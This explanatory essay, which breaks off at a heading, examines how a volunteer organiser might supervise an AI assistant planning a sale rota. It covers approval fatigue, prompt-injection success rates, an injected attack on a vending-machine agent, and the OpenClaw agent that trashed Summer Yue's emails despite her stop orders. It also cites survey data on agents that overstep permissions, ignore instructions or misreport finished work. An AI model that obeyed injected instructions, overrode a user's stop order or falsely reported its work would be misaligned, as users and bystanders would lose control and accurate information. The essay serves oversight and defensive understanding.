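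The announcement that extended dots to the Plus plan includes no failure rates, but it links to a system card describing how OpenAI tests dots' protections. Figures for earlier OpenAI systems give a rough idea of how often a model asks for confirmation when it should. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91.0% of such cases overall, 100% of those involving payments, and 99.9% of those involving high-stakes messages. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, *GPT 5.5* by the blogger thezvi reports 94% overall and almost 100% for payments and high-stakes messages.

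OpenAI has since moved to newer models, and dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. But the pattern still matters for the rota, because asking a volunteer to give up her Saturday lunch probably wouldn't count as a high-stakes message. If the assistant asked for the required approval in only 94% of such cases, it would send about one message in 17 without it.

### "Allow always" in Muse

A user can easily grant a standing permission by accident, as a case involving Meta's Muse shows. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* describes how Matt Robb, who makes technology videos, asked his Muse to sell some things on Facebook Marketplace. He complained publicly that it had given his home address to someone for a sale he hadn't agreed to.

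Robb had allowed this. Muse had written a message template that included the collection address, and he had ticked "allow always" instead of "allow one time". He expected Muse to check with him again before sharing the address, but it sent the message to everyone who made him an offer.

Muse stayed within the permission it had, so a more obedient model wouldn't have helped. The approval request should have stated what "always" would include. People are less likely to accept "Send your home address to anyone who makes an offer" by mistake than a general option to allow messages. An expiry date would also help, so that a permission given for one sale doesn't apply to the next.

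Permission to read can cause the same confusion. The columnist Jason Aten found that Muse's Mac app had read all his text messages, although he believed he had refused access. A Meta executive replied that users must opt in to message syncing. Aten argued that, even if he had clicked something without realising, a system shouldn't surprise people this way.

Dots limit this risk for purchases by requiring the user to approve each one. For messages, Tom's Guide recommends a Custom Rule stating that approval of one message doesn't permit any others. An organiser using either assistant would do well to decide on such limits before the first request appears.

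Robb's case ended badly, but people may also regret delegating a task that ends well, a reaction known as delegation regret. Suppose the assistant writes to the experienced helper without asking, and she agrees to come at noon. The organiser might still wish she had telephoned herself, so that she could ask after the helper's sick husband. Oh and colleagues found that unauthorised actions reduce trust even when the work is correct, which indirectly supports this. But their participants were reading about someone else's agent, so the study doesn't show how often people regret delegating their own affairs.

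If an unauthorised success also bothers the user, a company that counts only bad results will underestimate how often its assistant oversteps.

### When an approval request is worth the attention

An approval request takes up attention every time but is useful only when the user stops a mistake. The attention spent for each error caught is

*attention per caught error = attention per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)*

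Suppose the organiser spends 30 seconds on each request, 2% of the proposed actions are wrong, and she spots half of those. She catches one error in every 100 requests, which take her 50 minutes. Asking is worthwhile if a typical error would take more than 50 minutes to fix.

In the earlier example, a wrong shift change took 40 minutes of the organiser's time, so if only her time counts, the assistant shouldn't ask first. Including the helpers' time brings the total time lost to 100 minutes, which makes asking worthwhile. A company that tunes its assistant to save the user's time could therefore drop an approval request that the helpers would have wanted.

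If habit reduces the share of errors she catches to 10%, she spends 250 minutes of attention for each error she catches. At that rate, even the shift change is no longer worth asking her about.

| Attention per request | Errors caught | Attention per caught error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 50 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 250 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 5% | 50 minutes |

The last row shows why the formula is not enough on its own. Someone who clicks "approve" after a 3-second glance and catches 5% of errors spends 50 minutes per error caught, the same as the careful reader. But she misses 19 out of every 20 errors, while the careful reader misses 10. A designer therefore also has to consider how many errors get through.

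The error rate matters just as much. If one action in a thousand is wrong and the user catches half the errors, they spend over 16 hours reviewing actions for each error they catch. That is far too long to catch a draft saved by mistake, but it may be reasonable if the error would have emptied a bank account.

The formula leaves out the minutes a user wastes by rejecting good actions. It also leaves out a benefit of asking, which is that the organiser learns from each request what the assistant is doing. Approving an action may also affect who is legally responsible for it, but approval from someone who hasn't read the request does not protect the helpers.

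### Habitual approval

The best figures on how carefully people approve actions come from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If 98% of proposed actions are fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. To find out whether reviewers notice bad actions, someone has to know which actions are bad.

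Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers on a coding task. Partway through, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

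If a user spends 30 seconds reviewing each request and 2% of requests contain an error, catching 17% of the errors takes 147 minutes of attention per error caught. Catching only 5% takes 500 minutes per error caught. Each trivial request can make the important ones less useful, because it leaves the user with less attention for them.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. An organiser who sees a friend's name in a message will probably read it more carefully than a paid tester reads a command. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a product change, so it had an interest in figures that made human review look bad. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop during a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

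People also stop the assistant from asking for permission. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues saw similar behaviour inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, this rule removes most of the protection. A system that asks too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks rarely.

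One remedy is for the assistant to ask about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans and make a decision about them, though some rejections probably reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. The organiser could review the rota, the names and the messages together, then let the assistant carry out exactly what they approved.

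The other remedy is an automatic check that runs before any request reaches the user. Anthropic made the check the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

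If such a check removed 89% of the rota assistant's errors, 0.22% of its actions would still be wrong. An organiser who caught half of those would spend about seven and a half hours reviewing for each error she caught. But the 89% figure applies to plainly dangerous commands. No automatic check can take into account that two helpers have fallen out unless someone has entered that information. The check is better suited to catching deletions and leaks, so the organiser should focus her limited attention on requests that depend on what she knows about people.

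Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an assistant reads and may wrongly obey. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the outside material as text in the same context and can mistake one for the other. A stranger could send the organiser an offer of second-hand books with a line telling any AI assistant to forward the helpers' contact details. She might never notice the line, especially if it is white text on a white background.

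Proactive assistants are particularly exposed to attack because they read incoming messages without waiting for the user to open them. An attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to click on anything.

Recent models usually resist prompt injection, but not always. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into the chat by the user succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against its sibling model Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

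An attacker can also try more than once. If each email had an independent 3.77% chance of succeeding, twenty emails would give the attacker a 54% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. OpenAI's figures come from test environments and don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. But a low rate per message is less reassuring for an assistant that reads a whole mailbox every day.

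Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with the automatic check | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without it | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic check | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

Anthropic paid for the test and published the result, and the attacks were developed against one of its older models. The test also left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a new version of its check by the time the figures appeared. The figures are stronger evidence that an extra check helps than they are for a ranking of the companies. None of these tests covers dots as a finished product.

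Prompt injection is a reason to limit standing permissions, because an attacker who misleads the assistant can use every permission it already has. TechRepublic describes Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office. OpenAI's attack model got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used Vendy's permissions to set prices and manage orders, which it needed for its job.

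The organiser should therefore consider what a stranger could do with each standing permission. If she lets the assistant "send messages about the sale without asking", a stranger could use an injected instruction to make it send the contact list anywhere. Letting it "send one reminder to any of these twelve addresses" would save her about as many approvals, but the stranger could only make it bother those twelve people.

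Read-only research helps for the same reason. An instruction that a dot finds overnight can't make the research tools send anything. The dot can save private notes, though, and a misleading note might influence it the next day, when it can use tools to act. OpenAI launched its 2025 agent with memory switched off so that attackers couldn't extract data from it. Dots do have a memory, because a dot organising a rota needs to remember the helpers from one day to the next.

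An approval request can stop an attack if it shows the recipient and the content and the user reads them, but she may stop reading after fifty routine requests. TechRepublic recommends that ordinary software, separate from the model, check each action against what the user has authorised. It also recommends that a person still approve payments, password use, data exports, access changes and any destructive action.

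### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

An assistant can exceed its permission even without an outside attacker. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job might have belonged to someone else. The rota assistant would make the same mistake if the organiser told it to cancel Anne's shift and it picked the wrong Anne.

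On September 28, 2026, the day before dots launched, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within ..." according to CBS News. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played this down the next day, saying the model was "a little bit worse" on a few evaluations. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

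Neither Altman's comment nor the executive's included scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. But the decision shows that a newer model can be worse at respecting limits, even if it is better at the work. An assistant that switches to a new model might follow a user's existing Custom Rules less reliably.

OpenAI's November post describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit harm. The organiser can do something similar on a small scale by connecting only the mailbox she uses for the sale, restricting the assistant to the helpers' addresses, and approving the rota and its messages together. She can also pause a dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Limits built into the tools are most useful here because they don't depend on the model's judgment. If the assistant's messaging tool can send each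 of the twelve helpers only one fixed reminder, then a model that ignores its instructions can send at most twelve.

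## Supervising the work and checking the result

Once the organiser has approved the plan, the assistant asks the other experienced helper to come at noon, follows the replies and updates the rota. The organiser no longer has to watch for the helper's answer, but she has to check whether the assistant understood it. She is now supervising the assistant, and decades of research on automation suggest that this is harder than it looks.

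### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge observed in "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that automation leaves a human operator with two kinds of task. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes them as "to monitor" and "to take over". *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* applies her argument to AI assistants and explains why people struggle with both tasks.

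Monitoring is hard because people can't stay attentive to something that rarely goes wrong. In a classic experiment, even highly motivated people who watched for rare events found it difficult to keep their attention up for more than about half an hour. Taking over is hard because the operator has been thinking about something else and doesn't know how the trouble began. In 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. This contributed to the pilot's disorientation, and the Boeing 747 plunged 30,000 feet. (Operators who rarely do the work also lose the skill to do it, which makes taking over harder still.)

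People monitor a system less closely because it has worked well so far, which is called complacency. Early accident analyses found that pilots sometimes accepted whatever the autopilot did, or failed to act because it hadn't alerted them.

The organiser would face the takeover problem if a helper rang on Friday evening to say that she had never agreed to run the cash desk. If the organiser had arranged the swap herself, she would remember who said what. But the assistant arranged it, so before looking for a replacement she would have to work out whom it asked, what they answered and which version of the rota people have seen.

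*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software moved aircraft apart by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. Both versions dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and missed the same six. The students whose software moved aircraft by itself were slower to resolve the conflicts it missed.

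The students were slower even though the screen showed a log of everything the software did. The log had no entry for a conflict the software overlooked, so a student could read every line and still not know that two aircraft were about to meet.

Students in both groups also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a higher workload than usual. This is a problem for personal assistants, because people delegate most when they are overloaded. The effect of trust was less clear. Students resolved more of the missed conflicts when they trusted the software more than usual, but in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, responses slowed as trust rose.

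Griffiths and colleagues also summarise a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, to measure what changed as machines took over more of the work.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over | −0.34 |
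| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine work and probably less effort, though the workload result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It was also associated with poorer awareness and poorer performance after a failure. Not every experiment measured all four outcomes, and some found no loss.

The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An assistant is analysing the rota when it tells the organiser that nobody experienced is on the cash desk after noon. If it also tells her whom to ask, or only suggests a swap, it is choosing an action, and she may come to understand the rota less well even if she approves every change.

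### How far a personal assistant resembles an autopilot

A pilot or a plant operator watches one process continuously, and may have only seconds to respond when it fails. The organiser doesn't watch her assistant at all for most of the day, so the half-hour limit on attention hardly applies to her. She also usually has hours or days to correct a mistake. If she looks at the rota on Thursday and finds the wrong person on the cash desk, the mistake has done no lasting harm to the sale.

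In other ways the organiser is worse off than a pilot. Pilots practise handling failures in simulators, and they have instruments that show the state of the aircraft. Nobody trains the organiser to supervise software, and she has no instrument to show her that a helper is annoyed but hasn't said so. A rota is also harder to check than an altitude, which is either right or wrong, because it can have a name in every slot and still be a bad one.

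Drivers of partly automated cars are a closer comparison, since most of them have no training as supervisors either. The evidence on them is less consistent than accident stories suggest. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, for example, while others didn't. Jamieson and Skraaning question whether experiments of this kind can predict performance in a complex workplace at all. Their objection applies even more strongly to predicting how people will supervise an assistant at home.

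Still, the takeover problem also arises outside cockpits, whenever someone has to repair work she neither did nor followed. Complacency probably affects users of assistants too, but it depends on how reliable the assistant is. A user will stay alert if her assistant gets something wrong every day, but if errors become rare, she will relax and stop looking for the few that remain.

### What users report going wrong

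*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest picture of what people have to watch for when they delegate to AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI and agents. They looked for what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They didn't count cases where an agent simply couldn't solve a coding problem.

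The researchers drew up categories from 120 posts they selected by hand, then used GPT-5.1 to look for missing categories and classify the whole collection. The model identified 4,367 posts that described a failure, containing 6,623 separate instances of failure. The resulting taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of instances | What it could look like with the rota |
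|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The assistant keeps rechecking replies all night after everyone has answered |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It writes to a helper the organiser had ruled out |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports telling all twelve helpers when it told eleven |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It announces the new rota without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It agrees that the rota works although a slot is empty |
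| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It includes everyone's phone number in a group message |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | It fills the gap with the name of someone who hasn't agreed |

In the largest category, with 1,017 instances, the agent kept running without making progress. The next largest categories were ignoring an explicit instruction (863), departing from the expected course of the work, such as an agreed plan (763), and misreporting what the agent had done (679). In one post about misreporting, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one.

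In the collection, agents took a consequential step without permission more than three times as often as they asked when they should have carried on (276 instances against 81). This ratio may overstate the difference, because people are surely more likely to complain in public about a deleted file than about an unnecessary question.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people with long experience of AI agents to learn how users see these failures. Each participant read short scenarios about five of the categories, said whether the same thing had happened to them, and rated how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

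People tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and visibility across the 23 categories. They rated acting without permission, bypassing security controls and misreporting completed work as both severe and hard to notice. Asking too often, which users see immediately, received one of the lowest severity ratings, 1.93 out of 5.

These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody tested whether participants would notice the failures. Part of the correlation could also come from unease, if people rate a failure as more serious because they might miss it. But the pattern matters for supervision even if it is weaker than it appears, because a user who corrects only the failures she sees will correct the milder ones.

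People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They may have learned to handle it, or they may remember only the cases they noticed. Someone whose assistant leaked an address without her knowledge would say this had never happened to her. Only 1 of 14 participants reported that information had been exposed, but the true number could be higher.

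People's memories are also a poor guide to how well an assistant is working. Before they saw any scenarios, participants had to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure. Of those who later rated excessive flattery or apology, 81% said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. If the organiser tells a friend that her assistant is doing fine, she may mean only that she can't recall a problem.

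Users also seem to give little weight to the extra work that an agent's failures cause. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the fix and began to inspect every later change line by line instead of trusting the agent's summary. But that person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

The Reddit data show what can go wrong but not how often, because people choose what to post, and unusual or infuriating cases make better posts. A category's frequency on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of participants who had experienced it. The classifier was also cautious, finding about two-thirds of the failures that human readers identified. Most of the posts came from communities about coding or running models at home, and 77% of the participants worked in software engineering or research. Programmers can run tests and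 compare versions, but a volunteer organiser has few such aids, so an error that a programmer would notice in minutes might go unnoticed until Saturday.

Mittal and colleagues also found that the more common a failure was among participants, the less developed the research on it tended to be. Eleven of 17 participants had seen an agent keep running without making progress, a failure researchers have no agreed name for. Almost no participants reported information leaks, yet research on leaks has its own workshop and conference track. Leaks deserve that attention because they can do great harm, but there is less research to help people who have to watch over an assistant that never finishes.

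### Do experienced users supervise better?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses how people used Claude Code and other agents built on Anthropic's models, and shows how supervision changes as people get used to an agent.

New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

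Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. The company concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and it advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action.

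The reasons for interrupting partly support this. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Both suggest that users were paying attention. In 7% of cases, users already had enough help to continue alone, which has little to do with oversight.

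But the data don't show how many errors users missed. Suppose experienced users stop an agent in 9 turns out of 100, always for good reason. They catch 90% of its errors if it goes wrong in 10 turns, but only 30% if it goes wrong in 30. To measure the actual share, someone would have to plant errors in running work and count how many of them users catch, as Anthropic later did with approval requests.

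The interruption rate could also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more correction. These users are also an unusual group. The figures on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who tried the agent and distrusted it had probably left by then. Because Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, some of the change may only reflect people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

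Experienced users seem to supervise differently, but nobody knows yet whether they supervise better. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention can therefore go with better results, at least when the agent is improving.

On the most complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This reduces a supervisor's work only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary.

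Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare it with earlier versions and review it before release. Only 0.8% of actions by the agents its customers built appeared to be irreversible, and it gives emailing a customer as an example. Rearranging a rota mostly involves sending messages, so an organiser who follows the experts' method of stepping in when something looks wrong will often do so after the message has gone.

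### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an agent running on a Mac mini at her home, while it was tidying her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to."

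The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox that Yue called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session fills that space, the agent software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Yue believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

The agent then began to clear the inbox. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, Yue's screenshots show it announcing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She told it not to, then sent more orders from her phone in different words, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

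When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had broken her rule. It said it had saved a new "hard rule" in its memory file to show the plan and get explicit approval first, and promised this wouldn't happen again.

Nobody seems to have investigated the case independently, and the explanation about compaction is Yue's own, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as something she reported. But what happened is clear enough to show several weaknesses in supervision.

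Yue's weeks of success were weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed, and she said she had become overconfident. Even 20 faultless runs are compatible with an agent that fails 14% of the time, and they are evidence only about runs of the same kind. Compaction probably never happened in the toy inbox, so more trials there would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, an organiser who tests her assistant on a rota for three people should expect some new problems when she uses it for twelve.

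Yue also sent her stop orders to the system she was trying to stop. The model has to interpret a chat message like any other text, and the message may not affect an action that is already running. A reliable stop control works outside the model, by ending the process or cutting off its access to the mailbox. The user also has to be able to reach it when away from the machine, and Yue's was in another room.

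The agent's apology is weak evidence that the problem is solved. Putting the rule in a memory file is an improvement, because it should survive compaction better there than in a long conversation. But the model still has to read and follow it. A limit in the email tool, such as requiring a click from Yue for every 20 messages, would have held even if the agent forgot the rule.

She was at least lucky to be watching. Email programs usually keep trashed messages for a while, so a person who notices quickly can recover most of them, but someone who delegates the tidying and comes back a month later may find them permanently deleted.

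### How often delegation can fail and still save time

Supervising an assistant takes time whether or not the user finds a problem. Suppose a task would take the user 60 minutes. She spends 5 minutes instructing the assistant and 10 checking the result. If the result is useless, she does the whole task herself. Let *r* be the share of cases in which that happens.

*time with the assistant = 5 + 10 + 60r*

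This is less than 60 minutes as long as *r* is below 75%. She saves 33 minutes on average if one case in five needs full rework, and 15 minutes if half do.

The threshold is surprisingly high because a failed attempt wastes only the 15 minutes of instructing and checking. If failures create no extra work, delegation seems worthwhile even with a mediocre assistant. But if the assistant has sent wrong messages and the user needs another 40 minutes to apologise and explain, each failure takes 100 minutes and the threshold falls to 45%.

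Checking can take up all the time saved, even if the assistant never makes a mistake. In this example, someone who spends more than 55 minutes checking loses time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who watched over most of an agent's actions and found that the process took several times longer than doing the work alone.

The 75% figure depends above all on the user finding every bad result. Suppose that 20% of results are bad, that her 10-minute check reveals half of them, and that each one she misses takes up more of her time later. (For simplicity, every error she finds still means 60 minutes of rework.)

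*time with the assistant = 15 + error rate × (share caught × 60 + share missed × later cost)*

| Later cost of a missed error | Average saving with the check | Average saving without it | Error rate at which checked delegation stops saving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 33 minutes | 43 minutes | 75% |
| 180 minutes | 21 minutes | 19 minutes | 37.5% |
| 600 minutes | loses 21 minutes | loses 65 minutes | about 14% |

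If a missed error loses her no more time than redoing the task would, she should skip the check. If it loses her three hours, checking is just worthwhile. If it loses her ten hours, she shouldn't delegate the task to an assistant that fails one time in five, because even a careful user would lose time on average.

Checking pays for itself when

*error rate × share caught × (later cost − 60) > 10 minutes*

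A check becomes less worthwhile as the assistant improves. If only 5% of results are bad and a missed error takes up three hours, a 10-minute check saves an average of 3 minutes, so a sensible user will drop it. Her decision may be correct, even if it looks like complacency from outside. But once she stops checking, she has no way of knowing whether a model update has raised the error rate to 15%, where the check would save almost as much time as it takes.

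### What each kind of check can catch

The sums treat a check as 10 minutes of attention, but what the user looks at matters as much as how long she looks.

An activity log lists the actions an assistant has taken. It is the best place to discover one that the user didn't authorise, such as a message to a thirteenth person, provided that the software records each action itself and doesn't rely on the model's account. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that, after Yue's case, the researcher Kate Crawford argued for audits that trace an agent's work from end to end. A complete trace is much more useful for finding out why something went wrong than for noticing that it has. Mittal and colleagues point out that raw logs are chronological, so the user has to work out which action served which purpose. They suggest grouping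 actions by goal, so that the organiser would see in one place everything the assistant did to cover the cash desk.

A summary takes seconds to read and can reveal that the assistant misunderstood the task. If the assistant writes that the cash desk is covered until one, the organiser sees at once that it has the wrong time. But an assistant that has misread a reply will repeat the mistake in its summary, with no sign of doubt. The agent that skipped one file in 15 reported that everything was done. Mittal and colleagues therefore recommend evidence that comes from the system, such as screenshots or a short replay.

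In a spot check, the user compares part of the result with the original source. The organiser might open the helper's actual reply and check whether the assistant recorded "I'll try" as "yes" in the rota. Unlike reading a summary, this can catch false reports, but it misses errors in the parts she doesn't check. If one of twelve messages is wrong and she opens three at random, she has a 25% chance of finding it. She will do better by choosing the messages where an error would do the most damage, starting with the cash desk. A few random checks are still worth adding because they show her whether the assistant's error rate has changed.

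Undo makes an error easier to fix, but only after somebody has found it. This reduces the later burden shown in the table and can make a quick check sufficient. Undo doesn't work for the messages, and it helps with the spreadsheet only if the organiser notices the error in time.

A second AI model can compare every line of the rota with every reply, which a busy person won't do. It should be good at finding contradictions, double bookings and missing names. Using a separate model also avoids a failure that Mittal and colleagues recorded in 33 instances, in which an agent judged its own work too generously. But two models may make the same mistake, particularly if they read the same misleading email. Suppose the second model finds 80% of the errors and the organiser would normally find half. Together they would miss 10% if their misses were independent, but the real figure is likely to be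 higher, because the errors a careful model misses are the plausible ones, which people also miss.

| Method | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Unauthorised or repeated actions | Things the assistant failed to do |
| Summary | A misunderstood goal | False or mistaken reports |
| Spot check | Reports that don't match the source | Errors in the part nobody opened |
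| Undo | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Anything irreversible or found too late |
| Second model | Contradictions and omissions in the records | Facts that aren't in the records |

The organiser can combine these checks within her ten minutes. First, a second model can go through all the replies. She then reads the finished rota herself, because an empty slot will be visible there but not in a log of actions, and opens the original replies from the people whose shifts have changed. With the time left, she can phone the helper who is taking over the cash desk. This is the only one of these checks that doesn't depend on what the assistant read or wrote, and the helper may mention something that nobody put in an email.

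## Acting towards people who did not choose the assistant

An affected third party is a person or business that did not choose to use the assistant but is affected by what it does. The helper taking over the cash desk, for example, may learn only when the organiser phones her that software wrote the message asking her to come early. She can't see the assistant's log, set a rule for it or pause it. One change to the rota can affect all twelve helpers and the venue.

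### Who is affected by a new rota

| Who | What they can know | What they can refuse | What they can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers whose messages it reads | Usually nothing, because reading leaves no trace they can see | Only writing to the organiser at all | Very little, since they don't know what it has stored |
| Helpers it contacts | That software wrote the message, if the message says so | The request, at the risk of seeming unhelpful | Wording or pressure, if they can reach the organiser |
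| Helpers who get worse shifts | The new rota, but not the alternatives | The shift, though others may already rely on it | The result, if somebody can explain the reasons |
| The venue | What the assistant asks for | Anything outside the hire agreement | Breaches of that agreement |

The helper who mentioned that she had to leave at noon was writing to someone she knows. If the assistant saves a note that she tends to leave early, it may offer her fewer shifts next year. She would notice only that she was asked less often, and she couldn't correct the note because she has never seen it.

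Helpers can see when they have been given a worse shift, but they need to know the reason before they can argue against it. An organiser who made the rota herself could explain why she moved someone from children's books to the car park. If she only approved a plan that looked fine, she may have to ask the assistant, and a language model can write a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in the choice. Saving the rejected rotas would give helpers evidence they could use to challenge the decision.

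The venue is in a stronger position than the helpers. If the assistant asks the caretaker to open the hall an hour early, he can point to the hire agreement and say no without letting down a friend. A helper who dislikes her shift can stop volunteering as a last resort, but that won't get her a better one.

In each message, the assistant could say that it is an AI assistant writing for the organiser and give her phone number. That helps the people it contacts, but not those whose messages it only reads. The organiser would have to tell that second group beforehand that software reads the sale's mailbox, and offer them another way to reach her about anything private.

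### Which details the assistant may pass on

In her theory of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should move in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. In her view, whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to a specialist, but not to her employer.

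Suppose the helper's email says that she is leaving at noon for a hospital scan, which she told the organiser in confidence so that someone could cover her shift. The assistant can look for a replacement by saying that the cash desk needs cover from noon, which reveals nothing about her health. If it tells all twelve helpers about the scan, it breaks her confidence by sharing the information with people who don't need it to cover the shift.

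Contextual integrity explains why she can tell the organiser something and still object when eleven others hear it. Other ideas of privacy explain this less well. If privacy meant secrecy, she gave it up when she told the organiser, and if it meant consent, someone could argue that she consented by pressing "send".

These expectations are difficult to identify because people rarely write them down and because they differ between groups. In one group of volunteers, everyone knows about each other's medical operations, while in another, mentioning them would cause offence. Nissenbaum counts a break with existing expectations against a new practice at first, but people can still defend the practice if it serves the purposes and values of the setting better. Her theory therefore does not condemn a practice just for being new.

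It is also unclear whether the assistant counts as a recipient. If it is like a spreadsheet, only the organiser has received the helper's email. But if a company stores the email and uses it to build a profile, the company has received it too, on terms the helper never heard about. The organiser can't settle this by giving permission, because the information is about someone else.

Matt Robb's experience with Muse shows how broadly a permission can apply. It was appropriate to give his address to a buyer who had agreed to collect something, but not to everyone who made an offer. If he shared the house, ticking "allow always" would also have revealed the address of someone who had not been asked for permission.

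For the rota, a sensible default is to pass on only what the recipient needs to act. But a helper might give up her lunch to cover for someone having a scan and not to fill an unexplained gap, so an assistant trying hard to fill the shift has a reason to reveal the scan. It could ask the person having the scan whether it may mention the reason.

Mittal and colleagues collected Reddit posts from people who used agents, so the posts are a poor guide to how often assistants expose other people's details. A helper whose medical news has reached eleven people, for example, may not know that an assistant sent it.

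### Dishonest requests and vague instructions

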